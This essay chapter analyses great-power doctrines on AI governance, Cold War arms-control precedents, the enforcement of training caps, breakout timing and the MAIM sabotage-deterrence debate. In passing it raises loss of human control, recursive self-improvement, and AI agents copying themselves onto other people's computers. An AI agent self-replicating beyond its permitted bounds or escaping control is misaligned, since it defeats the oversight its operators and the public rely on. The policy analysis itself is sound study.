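The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, begins by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Two of its three parts are about faster innovation and more infrastructure at home. In the third, the Trump administration proposes to turn America's lead in chips, data centres and models into "an enduring global alliance" that uses American technology, while stopping adversaries from benefiting. The plan also promises to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. It says that the UN, the G7 and other organisations have promoted burdensome rules, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

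On this view, the United States is entitled to lead because it is ahead, and other countries consent by buying its products. Those countries get a supplier and perhaps a protector, but no vote. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

Trump took the same position at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), he called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", his term for AI, and would not allow it. Interfax-Ukraine quotes him as adding that Americans had just invented SI,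 which comes close to claiming that the invention gives them a right to lead. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) notes that he has also warned that wide-reaching international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

Trump seems to object mainly to international bodies in which weaker states or Chinese officials could constrain American companies. Taken literally, opposition to "anything to control" AI would rule out every cap on training. But at the same summit he agreed with Xi that humans should be involved in every major military operation, so he evidently doesn't count a bargain between two leaders as globalist.

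American conduct mostly matches this doctrine. Trump's government prefers AI companies to regulate themselves, according to Journal du Net's *Donald Trump rejette toute réglementation mondialiste de l'IA* (2026), and it has stayed outside China's new AI organisation. It has been less consistent about whom to supply. It still lets China buy H200 chips, but its November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia and Brazil, two countries that an alliance built on American technology would presumably want as customers.

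The doctrine may not last, either. In March 2024, under President Biden, the United States sponsored the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI, and China co-sponsored it. A later president could return to that approach.

### Chinese equality

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs bases its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) on the rights of states. It argues that every country, whatever its size or political system, should have an equal right to build and use AI, and that companies selling AI abroad should obey local law. It opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. The last objection is plainly aimed at American chip controls. The ministry wants decisions made by consensus and supports discussions within the UN about an institution to govern AI.

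The *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), issued at a Shanghai conference three days after the American plan, describes AI as a possible "international public good". It also calls for risk testing and for countries to share information about threats, so the Chinese approach addresses safety as well as equality and development.

*More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, is the most complete statement of Chinese doctrine. It calls sovereign equality the first principle of the UN Charter and urges countries to oppose "dominance by a few countries". It warns that without equality, international relations would become "a game among powers". A Chinese official who accepted this doctrine would find it hard to defend a draft treaty that let the United States and China rewrite Brazil's obligations.

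China's main institutional proposal is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Xi said at the 2025 APEC summit in South Korea could set governance rules (Reuters, *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade*, 2025). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month (CCTV News, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026). None of the first 29 belonged to the G7 or the European Union (The Business Times, *Waico*).

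The organisation was still being set up in November. On 9 November a Chinese spokesman said that it had 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify the agreement, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so the date may apply only to Russia.

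WAICO's announced work consists of sharing experience and technology, aligning national strategies, and running joint research and training. The Chinese spokesman said it would concentrate on practical help for the Global South. None of this would limit training runs in China or elsewhere. So far, WAICO is clearer evidence of whose support China wants than of how China would govern frontier AI.

WAICO also fits awkwardly with China's emphasis on the UN. In 2023 China supported discussing an AI institution within the UN framework, and in the white paper, a month before the signing, it warned against "reinventing the wheel". WAICO is an independent organisation based in Shanghai, though its founders promise to follow the purposes of the UN Charter. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres,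 attended the launch and called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, so he apparently did not see WAICO as a rival to the UN.

China's contribution to the UN's regular budget rose from less than 1 per cent of the total in 2000 to over 20 per cent in 2025, according to the white paper. It is less certain whether China will pay for its larger ambitions. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) finds a tension in the white paper between those ambitions and financial restraint.

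China's conduct departs furthest from its doctrine where its own security or trade is involved. It rejected an international tribunal's 2016 ruling on the South China Sea. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many goods containing even traces of Chinese rare earths, and that it would scrutinise uses in advanced chips and military AI more closely. The rule, which China suspended in a trade truce the next month, was a unilateral measure of the kind its AI initiative condemns. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that Xi again criticised countries that define national security too broadly at the Shanghai conference in July 2026.

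### Russia and the European Union

Russia calls for multipolarity, an order with several centres of power in which no single state can dictate to the rest. Russia and China jointly endorsed this idea in 1997. Russia's 2023 foreign policy concept describes the country as one of the world's sovereign centres of development and mentions its permanent seat on the Security Council and its nuclear arsenal. Multipolarity is therefore less egalitarian than it sounds, because most states are not poles. It would fit well with legalised hegemony if Russia were one of the hegemons.

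On AI, Russia mostly supports Chinese initiatives. It is a founding member of WAICO and belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose leaders want to coordinate AI rules "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty", according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. Russia's invasion of Ukraine casts doubt on its commitment to that principle. Russia has no leading laboratory, so it would gain more from a seat in a directorate than it would lose from a cap on training. Trump has treated Russia as a peer in general diplomacy, at least by announcing a three-way meeting with Xi and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen.

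The EU bases its AI rules on individual rights as well as product safety. Its AI Act bans practices such as social scoring and the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. These bans rest on the idea that some uses of AI are wrong even when a government wants them, which conflicts with China's demand for respect for each country's social system. The act also gives the EU authority over American companies that sell in Europe, which Washington resents. But it exempts military and national security uses, which make up much of what a great-power directorate would have to discuss.

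### The problem of admitting to privilege

Both leading powers would have trouble justifying a directorate, but for different reasons. In 1974 Deng Xiaoping told the UN that China would never seek to be a superpower, and that other peoples should oppose it if it became one. In 2009 Premier Wen Jiabao told President Obama that China disagreed with the idea of a "G2", in which the two countries would run world affairs. Part of the conflict with Simpson's theory is about wording, since the Chinese term for hegemony suggests bullying, while Simpson uses the word for a position that others recognise in law. But China's stated position would conflict even with a lawful directorate, which would give China rights that Laos and Kazakhstan lacked.

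Yet China already has such rights and values them. In the white paper it describes its permanent Security Council seat as a duty, supports the non-proliferation system, and takes credit for promoting a joint statement on nuclear war by the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. It wants more Council seats for developing countries, but it has never offered to give up its veto. Its objection to domination by "a select few developed nations" also leaves some room for its own privileges, since it calls itself both the largest developing country and a "responsible major country". Its practice suggests it can accept legalised hegemony when the Charter or a widely accepted treaty grants the privilege.

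American doctrine accepts hierarchy but not an equal partner. Trump called his October 2025 meeting with Xi a "G2", yet his administration's plan treats China as a rival whose influence in international bodies it must counter. To govern AI jointly with China, he would have to explain why a country he says is losing the race should have a veto over the United States.

China could most easily defend a directorate under the UN, but Trump seems least likely to accept that arrangement. He prefers deals between leaders, which China could accept if each side restrained only itself and neither claimed authority over other countries. A mutual cap on training could take this form, much as the American and Soviet missile agreements did. The objection is therefore stronger against two powers governing everyone else than against two powers limiting themselves. A cap would eventually need to include other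 countries, since their developers might catch up, but Washington and Beijing could begin without first settling what gives them the right to bind others.

### Disagreement about the danger

The powers agree most about misuse. China's 2023 initiative and the American plan both cover malicious users, and both governments have reason to fear that AI will help someone build a biological weapon. They also share a concern about losing human control of AI, though less equally. Xi wants AI "always under human control". The White House promised in its plan to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks". Those could include loss of control, but the promise commits the White House to very little.

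China and the United States disagree much more about political content. China's initiative opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". Drexel (2026) points out in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that Chinese regulations require AI systems to uphold "core socialist values". The American plan calls for AI that protects free speech, and it directs officials to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship.

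If a user in Shanghai asks an American chatbot about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, the Chinese government might regard a full answer as interference, while the US government might regard a refusal as censorship. No joint safety standard could satisfy both governments on this point. Negotiators could leave political speech out of the standard and test only for dangers such as help with pathogens. Persuasion would be harder to separate from political speech, because both governments fear foreign propaganda but disagree about what counts as such.

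The most difficult fear is that the other side will win. Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute argues that a country has to work at building its values into AI. He thinks China is doing this much more deliberately than the United States, and fears that Chinese systems will spread surveillance and censorship. Chinese leaders fear, in turn, that American technology will weaken the Communist Party's control. These fears go beyond relative gains, because a government may think the winner would change how the loser's society is run.

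The numerical example from the previous section shows how much this matters. There, falling behind was worth 0 to a power, and the chance of disaster was 8 per cent with one racer and 12 per cent with two. A power did better by holding back if it was more than 25 per cent confident that its rival would do the same. Now suppose that falling behind is worth −20 because the winner would threaten the power's political system. The payoff from holding back while the rival races falls from −8 to −28, and the other payoffs stay the same. Holding back is now the better choice only if the power is more than 87.5 per cent confident that its rival will also hold back.

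In the most dangerous case, where the chances of disaster are 8 and 16 per cent, holding back was better whatever the rival did. When a power fears losing more, holding back is better only if it is more than 85 per cent confident that its rival will hold back too. Ideological fear can therefore lead a power to race when the risk of disaster would otherwise have deterred it.

But that fear may be exaggerated. Drexel himself thinks neither country is likely to get far enough ahead to spread its values unchallenged, since Chinese laboratories trail by only months. He also doubts that winning would protect American values, because American companies have built tools that weaken democracy and have helped China build its surveillance system. If he is right, a government that fears its rival's ideology has less reason to race than it thinks.

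### What Cold War rivals needed to agree on

Drexel also replies to the objection as a whole. In 1945, he argues, hardly anyone could have predicted the treaties and inspections that later governed nuclear weapons. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union built much of that system out of self-interest, while each hoped the other's way of life would fail. He adds that the powers competed even over cooperation. President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology helped lead to the IAEA and was also a propaganda victory.

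Smallpox is an even clearer case of rivals cooperating. A Soviet deputy health minister proposed a worldwide eradication campaign in 1958. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, D. A. Henderson, led the intensified programme that began in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Neither superpower had to accept the other's view of world order. But smallpox vaccine gave neither of them a military advantage, so the case mainly supports cooperation to prevent AI accidents and misuse by terrorists.

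The agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in one week in May 1972 are a better test of this objection. One set rules to prevent collisions and mock attacks between their navies. Another limited missile defences, and a third limited long-range missiles. In a fourth, the Basic Principles of Relations, they promised not to seek unilateral advantage at each other's expense. The naval agreement outlasted the Soviet Union, and the treaty on missile defences lasted until the United States left it in 2002. The Basic Principles were in trouble within about eighteen months. American leaders thought the document should restrain Soviet activity in the developing world, while Soviet leaders thought it recognised them as equals and left them free to support revolutions.

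The same two governments made all four agreements, under the same leaders and with the same fear of nuclear war. The specific rules lasted much better than the Basic Principles, the statement about international order, which suggests that fear was enough for limits on weapons but not for joint management of the world. Agreements from one week in 1972 cannot prove a general rule, however, and the Basic Principles were also vague, which would have caused disputes even between friendly governments.

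In October 1973 Israel and Egypt were still fighting after a ceasefire that the United States and the Soviet Union had arranged. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed sending American and Soviet troops to enforce it, and warned that he might act alone if the Americans refused. Both governments wanted the fighting to stop, but the United States did not want to give Soviet troops a recognised role in the Middle East. It refused and put its forces on a higher nuclear alert. The Security Council then sent a UN force without troops from any permanent member. Both superpowers feared escalation, but they did not enforce the ceasefire jointly because they disagreed about who had the right to act in the region.

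Even the successful cases rested on a little more than fear. By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union each accepted that the other would survive and could retaliate, and their treaties protected that situation. This is close to Kissinger's modest kind of legitimacy. Washington and Beijing may lack even that mutual acceptance if Washington still hopes to defeat China in AI and Beijing thinks Washington wants to keep China down permanently. Their disagreement over what to call their AI dialogue may be a sign of this.

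### What each doctrine would permit

The following table infers from each doctrine, and from how each power has acted, which levels of cooperation it would probably allow.

| Power | Notification | Shared norm | Verified limit | Joint enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, between governments | Yes, if no international body runs it | Only if it keeps the American lead | Yes, with allies; doubtful with China |
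| China | Yes | Yes, preferably through the UN | Only if it treats both powers equally | Only through the Security Council |
| Russia | Yes | Yes, if Russia is a party | Only on equal terms | Only where Russia has a veto |
| European Union | Yes | Yes, if it respects rights | Probably, for civilian AI | Sanctions and market rules, preferably with UN approval |

Rival views of order can interfere even with notification, which looks like the easiest form of cooperation. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan, and Chinese officials left American calls unanswered for hours. The two countries had agreed three years earlier to hold military maritime consultations, but they disagreed, and still do, about whether American military aircraft may operate so close to China without permission. A hotline about runaway AI agents could have a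 similar problem if one government thought the other had no right to run the agents.

Verified limits expose the sharpest difference between the United States and China. American doctrine is to protect a lead in AI, while Chinese doctrine is that countries have equal rights to develop it, and a cap that froze the present gap could hardly satisfy both. The two governments might avoid the issue by banning specific dangerous activities at any level of capability, such as letting AI agents copy themselves onto other people's computers, since neither would have to admit that it was ahead or behind.

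The Security Council offers a possible compromise on enforcement against private groups. A resolution modeled on Resolution 1540 could require every country to stop terrorists from misusing frontier AI. This would satisfy China's demand for UN authority and preserve Russia's privileged status. The United States could veto the text, and the rule would mainly bind other people, but Trump might still regard it as globalist regulation.

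## The objection that nobody can enforce rules on a great power

Suppose the United States and China had kept to a training cap for two years, and American intelligence then found that a Chinese laboratory had trained a model far above the cap. No court could compel Beijing to stop, and China could veto any action by the Security Council. The only state strong enough to respond would be the United States, China's main rival, whose accusations many governments would distrust. China would be in much the same position if an American company broke the cap.

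Realists conclude that a great power keeps an agreement only as long as it wants to. If both governments expect that of each other, neither has much reason to accept a burdensome limit.

### When cheating pays

Whether a government gains by cheating depends on the benefit of cheating undetected (B), the penalty if it is caught (S), and the chance that others catch it (p). If a government that is caught gets none of the benefit, its average gain from cheating is (1 − p)B − pS. Cheating brings an average loss when pS is greater than (1 − p)B.

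If B = 10 and the chance of detection is 0.5, the penalty must exceed 10. If the chance of detection rises to 0.9, a penalty of just over 1.1 is enough. Good inspection can therefore make up for weak punishment. This is encouraging because states can seldom punish a great power severely.

That result depends on the cheater losing what it gained. A government that has trained an illegal model can promise to delete it, but the weights fit on a few disks and nobody can prove that no copy survives. If the cheater keeps the whole benefit, the penalty must exceed B/p, and better detection helps much less.

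| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if a caught cheater gains nothing | Penalty needed if it keeps the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 11.1 |

The penalty for cheating includes everything the cheater loses, such as trade, reputation and the other side's restraint. Deterrence depends on how large the cheater expects these losses to be, and governments planning something secret tend to underestimate them.

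### Breakout

The calculation also assumes that the other power can still impose the penalty when it discovers the breach. In a breakout, a state quickly exceeds an agreed limit to win a decisive advantage before others can respond. Negotiators designed the 2015 nuclear deal so that Iran would need about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. That would give other governments time to notice a breakout, debate a response and act.

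An AI breakout could be much faster. Sixteen H100 chips can do about 10²² FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take sixteen weeks to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and 100,000 chips would take eleven days. A secret data centre would probably be closer to the smaller size. A government that broke the agreement openly, by expelling inspectors from its declared sites, could use the larger one. These are only the times needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and nobody knows how much training would give a country a decisive advantage. Grok 4 probably took several times 10²⁶ FLOP and did not give the United States one.

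Let q be the chance that the penalty comes soon enough to matter once the other side has detected the breach. The chance of effective punishment is then pq, which replaces p in the original condition. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, pq is 0.18, and the penalty needed to deter a cheater that hopes to win 10 rises from 1.1 to about 46. If the cheater hopes to win 100, the penalty must exceed 455. If q is zero, no threatened penalty will deter the cheater, because nobody will be able to impose it in time.

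The Stanford political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could make a nuclear-armed rival helpless (chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, RAND, 2025). An attacker would have to disable a huge number of weapons at once, in an operation that nobody could fully rehearse, while the defender used decoys, moved weapons at random and kept systems off any network. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a government from smuggling bombs into its enemy's cities in advance. North Korea's nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion despite its tiny economy. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders.

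If he is right, the loser of an AI race would probably keep its independence, so winning is worth less than people who favour racing suppose. His argument does less to solve the problem of punishing violations. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war to prevent an invasion, but few would believe the same threat over an illegal training run. It would have to use economic or covert penalties, and a country with much better AI might be able to withstand those. Karl Mueller of RAND adds in the same volume that leaders will act on what they believe about AI. A government might therefore attack because it feared an impossible breakout.

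### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. A member that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. From about 1973 the Soviet government secretly and greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

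In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The United States asked about the outbreak in March 1980. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. During the 1980s the US government publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but it never filed a formal complaint with the UN Security Council.

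Much better evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The American and British governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private, partly because they needed him for agreements on Germany and nuclear weapons. Their experts visited four sites in January 1991, where their hosts were often evasive. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and ordered an end to it. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years. The US government says Russia still has an offensive programme.

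The other parties therefore needed about sixteen years to get good evidence, and they imposed no serious penalty once they had it. Weak verification explains the delay, but the lack of a serious penalty came from how much else Washington and London wanted from Moscow. A United States that caught China cheating on AI would also have trade, Taiwan and nuclear weapons to think about.

### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

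The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was much easier to check. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and destroyed almost 2,700 of them by 1991. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and each side then relied on its own intelligence.

American officials say Russia began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. By their account, Russia fired it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for some kinds of missile, and over shorter distances from a mobile one. Neither kind of test looked illegal by itself, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. The Obama administration raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and announced a violation in July 2014. By early 2017, American officials were saying Russia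 had deployed the missile.

Russia denied all this. It claimed the missile's range was just under 500 kilometres, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles. Washington tried diplomacy, trade restrictions on two Russian companies and research on a missile of its own, none of which changed Russian policy. It left the treaty in August 2019 and within three weeks tested a missile with a range the treaty had banned. It had another reason to leave, because the treaty did not cover China, which had built many such missiles.

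Eleven years passed between the first reported test and the end of the treaty. The delay did limited damage because Russian ships and aircraft could already fire similar missiles. A government that broke an AI cap for even one year might gain more than the United States' entire current lead.

Both of these cases are Russian, but American governments have also abandoned limits, more often by withdrawing legally, as they did from the treaty on missile defences in 2002. A state that withdraws with proper notice does not face the penalties for cheating. Russia responded to the American withdrawal the next day by abandoning START II, another nuclear treaty, which had never come into force.

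### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and let each inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and did not resume. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States withheld data in return. The treaty expired in February 2026.

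Nothing has replaced it. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*, Russia says it offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but received no answer. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in August that Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that included China. China resists because its arsenal is much smaller, and Russia wants any future talks to take account of British and French weapons.

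Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November on a declaration that promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. They announced no arms control talks, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

New START's last years give some support to the view that great powers can restrain themselves without enforcement. The US State Department thought Russia stayed close to the warhead limit after inspections stopped, though it may have gone slightly over in 2024. Each side could load spare warheads onto its missiles if the other did so first. Neither had much to gain by going first, since a few hundred extra warheads would not have let it escape retaliation. A country that broke an AI agreement might gain much more from an extra year of training.

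### The penalties available

The easiest response for a power that catches its rival cheating is to do the same. It needs nobody's permission to resume training, and the cheater then no longer benefits from its rival's restraint. But the threat to respond this way may fail when the two governments disagree about the danger, because it is less credible from the government that takes the danger more seriously. In the earlier example of two powers deciding whether to race, suppose Beijing puts the chance of disaster at 2 per cent with one racer and 4 per cent with two, while Washington puts it at 8 and 16 per cent. Beijing expects a payoff of 8 from cheating alone and only 5 from mutual restraint. Washington expects −11 if it matches the breach and −8 if it does not, so it would prefer not to match it. If Beijing knows this, it has no reason to fear that Washington will race.

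Withholding chips and chipmaking tools would hurt China more than a complaint would, but the United States already withholds many of them and cannot threaten to cut off what it does not supply. An agreement could create a usable penalty by letting China buy a set number of chips each quarter for as long as it complied. China could similarly make its rare earth exports conditional on American compliance. Neither measure would work quickly, because chips already in a data centre keep running for years. A cheater could finish training on its current cluster, and the supply cut would weaken only its next one.

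In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest a milder form of exclusion, a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for telling military AI systems apart from civilian ones, for example through distinct hardware. Companies would join to keep their access to lucrative markets. The threat of losing that access could discipline a company, but a government that wanted a decisive weapon would probably accept the lost sales.

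Sanctions on a large economy are expensive for whoever imposes them. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent, and China raised its own to 125 per cent. Both governments cut them sharply about five weeks later. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and cut off much of the country's supply of technology, but Russia kept fighting. Sanctions can make a breach costly over several years, so they are useful against a slow arms build-up but probably not against a breakout.

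That leaves sabotage, which acts directly on the forbidden project. A state could corrupt a training run, disable a data centre's cooling or bomb the building. Successful sabotage would harm the cheater and reduce its benefit from cheating, and could do so before a breakout succeeded, though the attempt could also start a war.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence based on sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to break treaties that have no force behind them. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

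Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is an alternative to joint governance because it needs no common institution. Washington does not have to accept Beijing as an equal or agree with it about international order. Each government decides for itself which projects it will not tolerate, and the other has to take its likely reaction into account.

The argument has several assumptions, most of which its critics dispute. It assumes that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals, perhaps even by overcoming their nuclear weapons. The rivals could not trust its promises not to do so, and they would be in danger if it lost control of the system. They would therefore rather risk conflict than let the project finish, and the leading state would rather slow down than fight. The project must also be visible and vulnerable. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and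 Khoja, 2025) cites enormous data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground, poor security at most laboratories, and fragile supply chains for the best chips.

The clearest trigger in the proposal is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and a short lead could become decisive. Rivals would start with espionage and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The leading state could back down at any point.

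Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that keeping this stable would take some work. They want governments to tell one another what would provoke them, build data centres away from cities and accept transparency measures such as inspections. They also want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a breakout.

#### Knowing when to strike

Progress towards superintelligence is harder to recognise than a nuclear launch. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, lists this as one of seven differences from nuclear deterrence. A state that develops AI gradually may never take a single step that seems worth a war.

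*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, whose researchers later wrote the draft treaty, argues that a model that gets better at ordinary programming usually gets better at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict how good it will be. If rivals wait until AI systems are doing all the research, they may have only days or weeks left to act. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make states accept inspections, but without inspections a government would struggle to know when to carry out the threat.

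Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also think deterrence can work even if its limits are vague. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, but nobody has taken down the American power grid.

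The comparison with the power grid is imperfect. A government that attacks a power grid knows it is doing something hostile, even if it does not know what the response will be, but an AI company could cross a vague line without realizing it by giving its models a little more of the research each month. Talks between governments might clarify where the line is, but they would have to do so before the companies reached it. Nobody has seen a recursion, so a strategy that depends on one taking months is a gamble.

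#### Whether sabotage would work

MIRI expects sabotage to delay an AI project but doubts it would stop one. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises that MIRI mentions, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample.

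Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. It could make the riskiest methods less attractive, force the state to spend money on protection, and show that its rivals were willing to go further. If the state then hid or fortified its project, its rivals would have clearer evidence of its intentions.

If the leader is six to ten months ahead, a rival that repeatedly delayed it by several months might draw nearly level, and it could narrow the gap further by stealing the model's weights. But both states may still reach superintelligence, so this kind of sabotage would do more to preserve the balance of power than to protect anyone from a system that escaped control.

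#### Whether anyone would dare

An attack on a great power's data centres might provoke a much larger one. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. China might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war. The United States could encourage that conclusion by protecting its data centres and promising massive retaliation. The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr also doubts that a limited attack would be enough. He objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

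Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard when they compare it with nuclear retaliation. A saboteur acts before the danger arrives, so it does not need forces that can survive a first strike. The target does not have to know who did it, because a ruined training run sets the project back either way. Hendrycks and Khoja are right, at least for covert sabotage. Their closest example of prevention is the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme.

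But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. The record of great powers facing each other is less encouraging for MAIM. In 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before it tested its first bomb. They sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action, found no interest, and let the test go ahead. In 1969, during border clashes with China, Soviet officials hinted at a strike but never carried it out. China was far weaker then than either superpower. Governments that feared superintelligence more than they had feared a Chinese bomb might behave differently, but they would also be attacking a much stronger country than China was in the 1960s.

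#### Whether it would make war less likely

Mazarr fears what he and two colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each government would watch the other's laboratories for signs of an approaching breakthrough, with poor information and a strong fear of acting too late. The leading state would also have a reason to hurry, since superintelligence might enable it to block any attack.

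Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these dangers come from the race itself. Governments would spy on one another and consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM, so it would be better to agree on warnings and gradual steps. That is a good reason to discuss escalation in advance, but a weaker one to adopt sabotage as a doctrine, because a doctrine could lead officials to plan for sabotage and their rivals to expect it.

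Mazarr proposes almost the reverse. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small advances, with no single moment that would let one country dominate. Under his "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI development. They would back this up with better intelligence gathering, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and well-protected data centres and infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly propose to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

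The disagreement about protecting data centres also matters for any treaty. The two governments could use sabotage to enforce a training cap only if data centres remained vulnerable to attack, but leaving them vulnerable would also risk an accidental war. Which option is safer depends on how suddenly a decisive advantage could arrive. Mazarr's strategy seems better for a slow transition, but it offers little help if recursive self-improvement succeeds within six months.

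MAIM also becomes more like joint government as its supporters make it more stable. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the more stable forms would include verification and enforcement, and they see the threat of sabotage as a way to get states to negotiate. MIRI would set the limit earlier, at chip production or large concentrations of chips, which outsiders can observe more easily. Its researchers later drafted a treaty that combined chip inspections with a right to attack violators. Such a treaty would require much of the agreement about limits that MAIM was supposed to do without.

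### Whether reciprocity is quick enough

A different reply to the objection is that agreements among equals do not need an authority to punish violations. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Robert Axelrod showed that selfish players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they expect to play it many times. Each player cooperates as long as the other does.

The case of a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk shows how rules can be enforced between great powers. American satellites spotted the radar in 1983 at a site where the treaty on missile defences prohibited it. The United States stayed in the treaty but made clear that the radar was an obstacle to new agreements. The Soviet government stopped building it in 1987, admitted the violation in 1989, and took it down. Gorbachev wanted those agreements, but Soviet leaders in a more hostile period might not have.

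Reciprocity can work even when governments are slow to respond. If the payoffs from the least dangerous case are yearly values (5 for mutual restraint, 8 for racing alone and 1 when both race), a cheater gains 3 a year until its rival responds and loses 4 a year afterwards. Over ten years, the cheater comes out ahead only if the response takes more than about 5.7 years. The United States took five or six years to confront Russia over its missile, so even that response would have been roughly in time.

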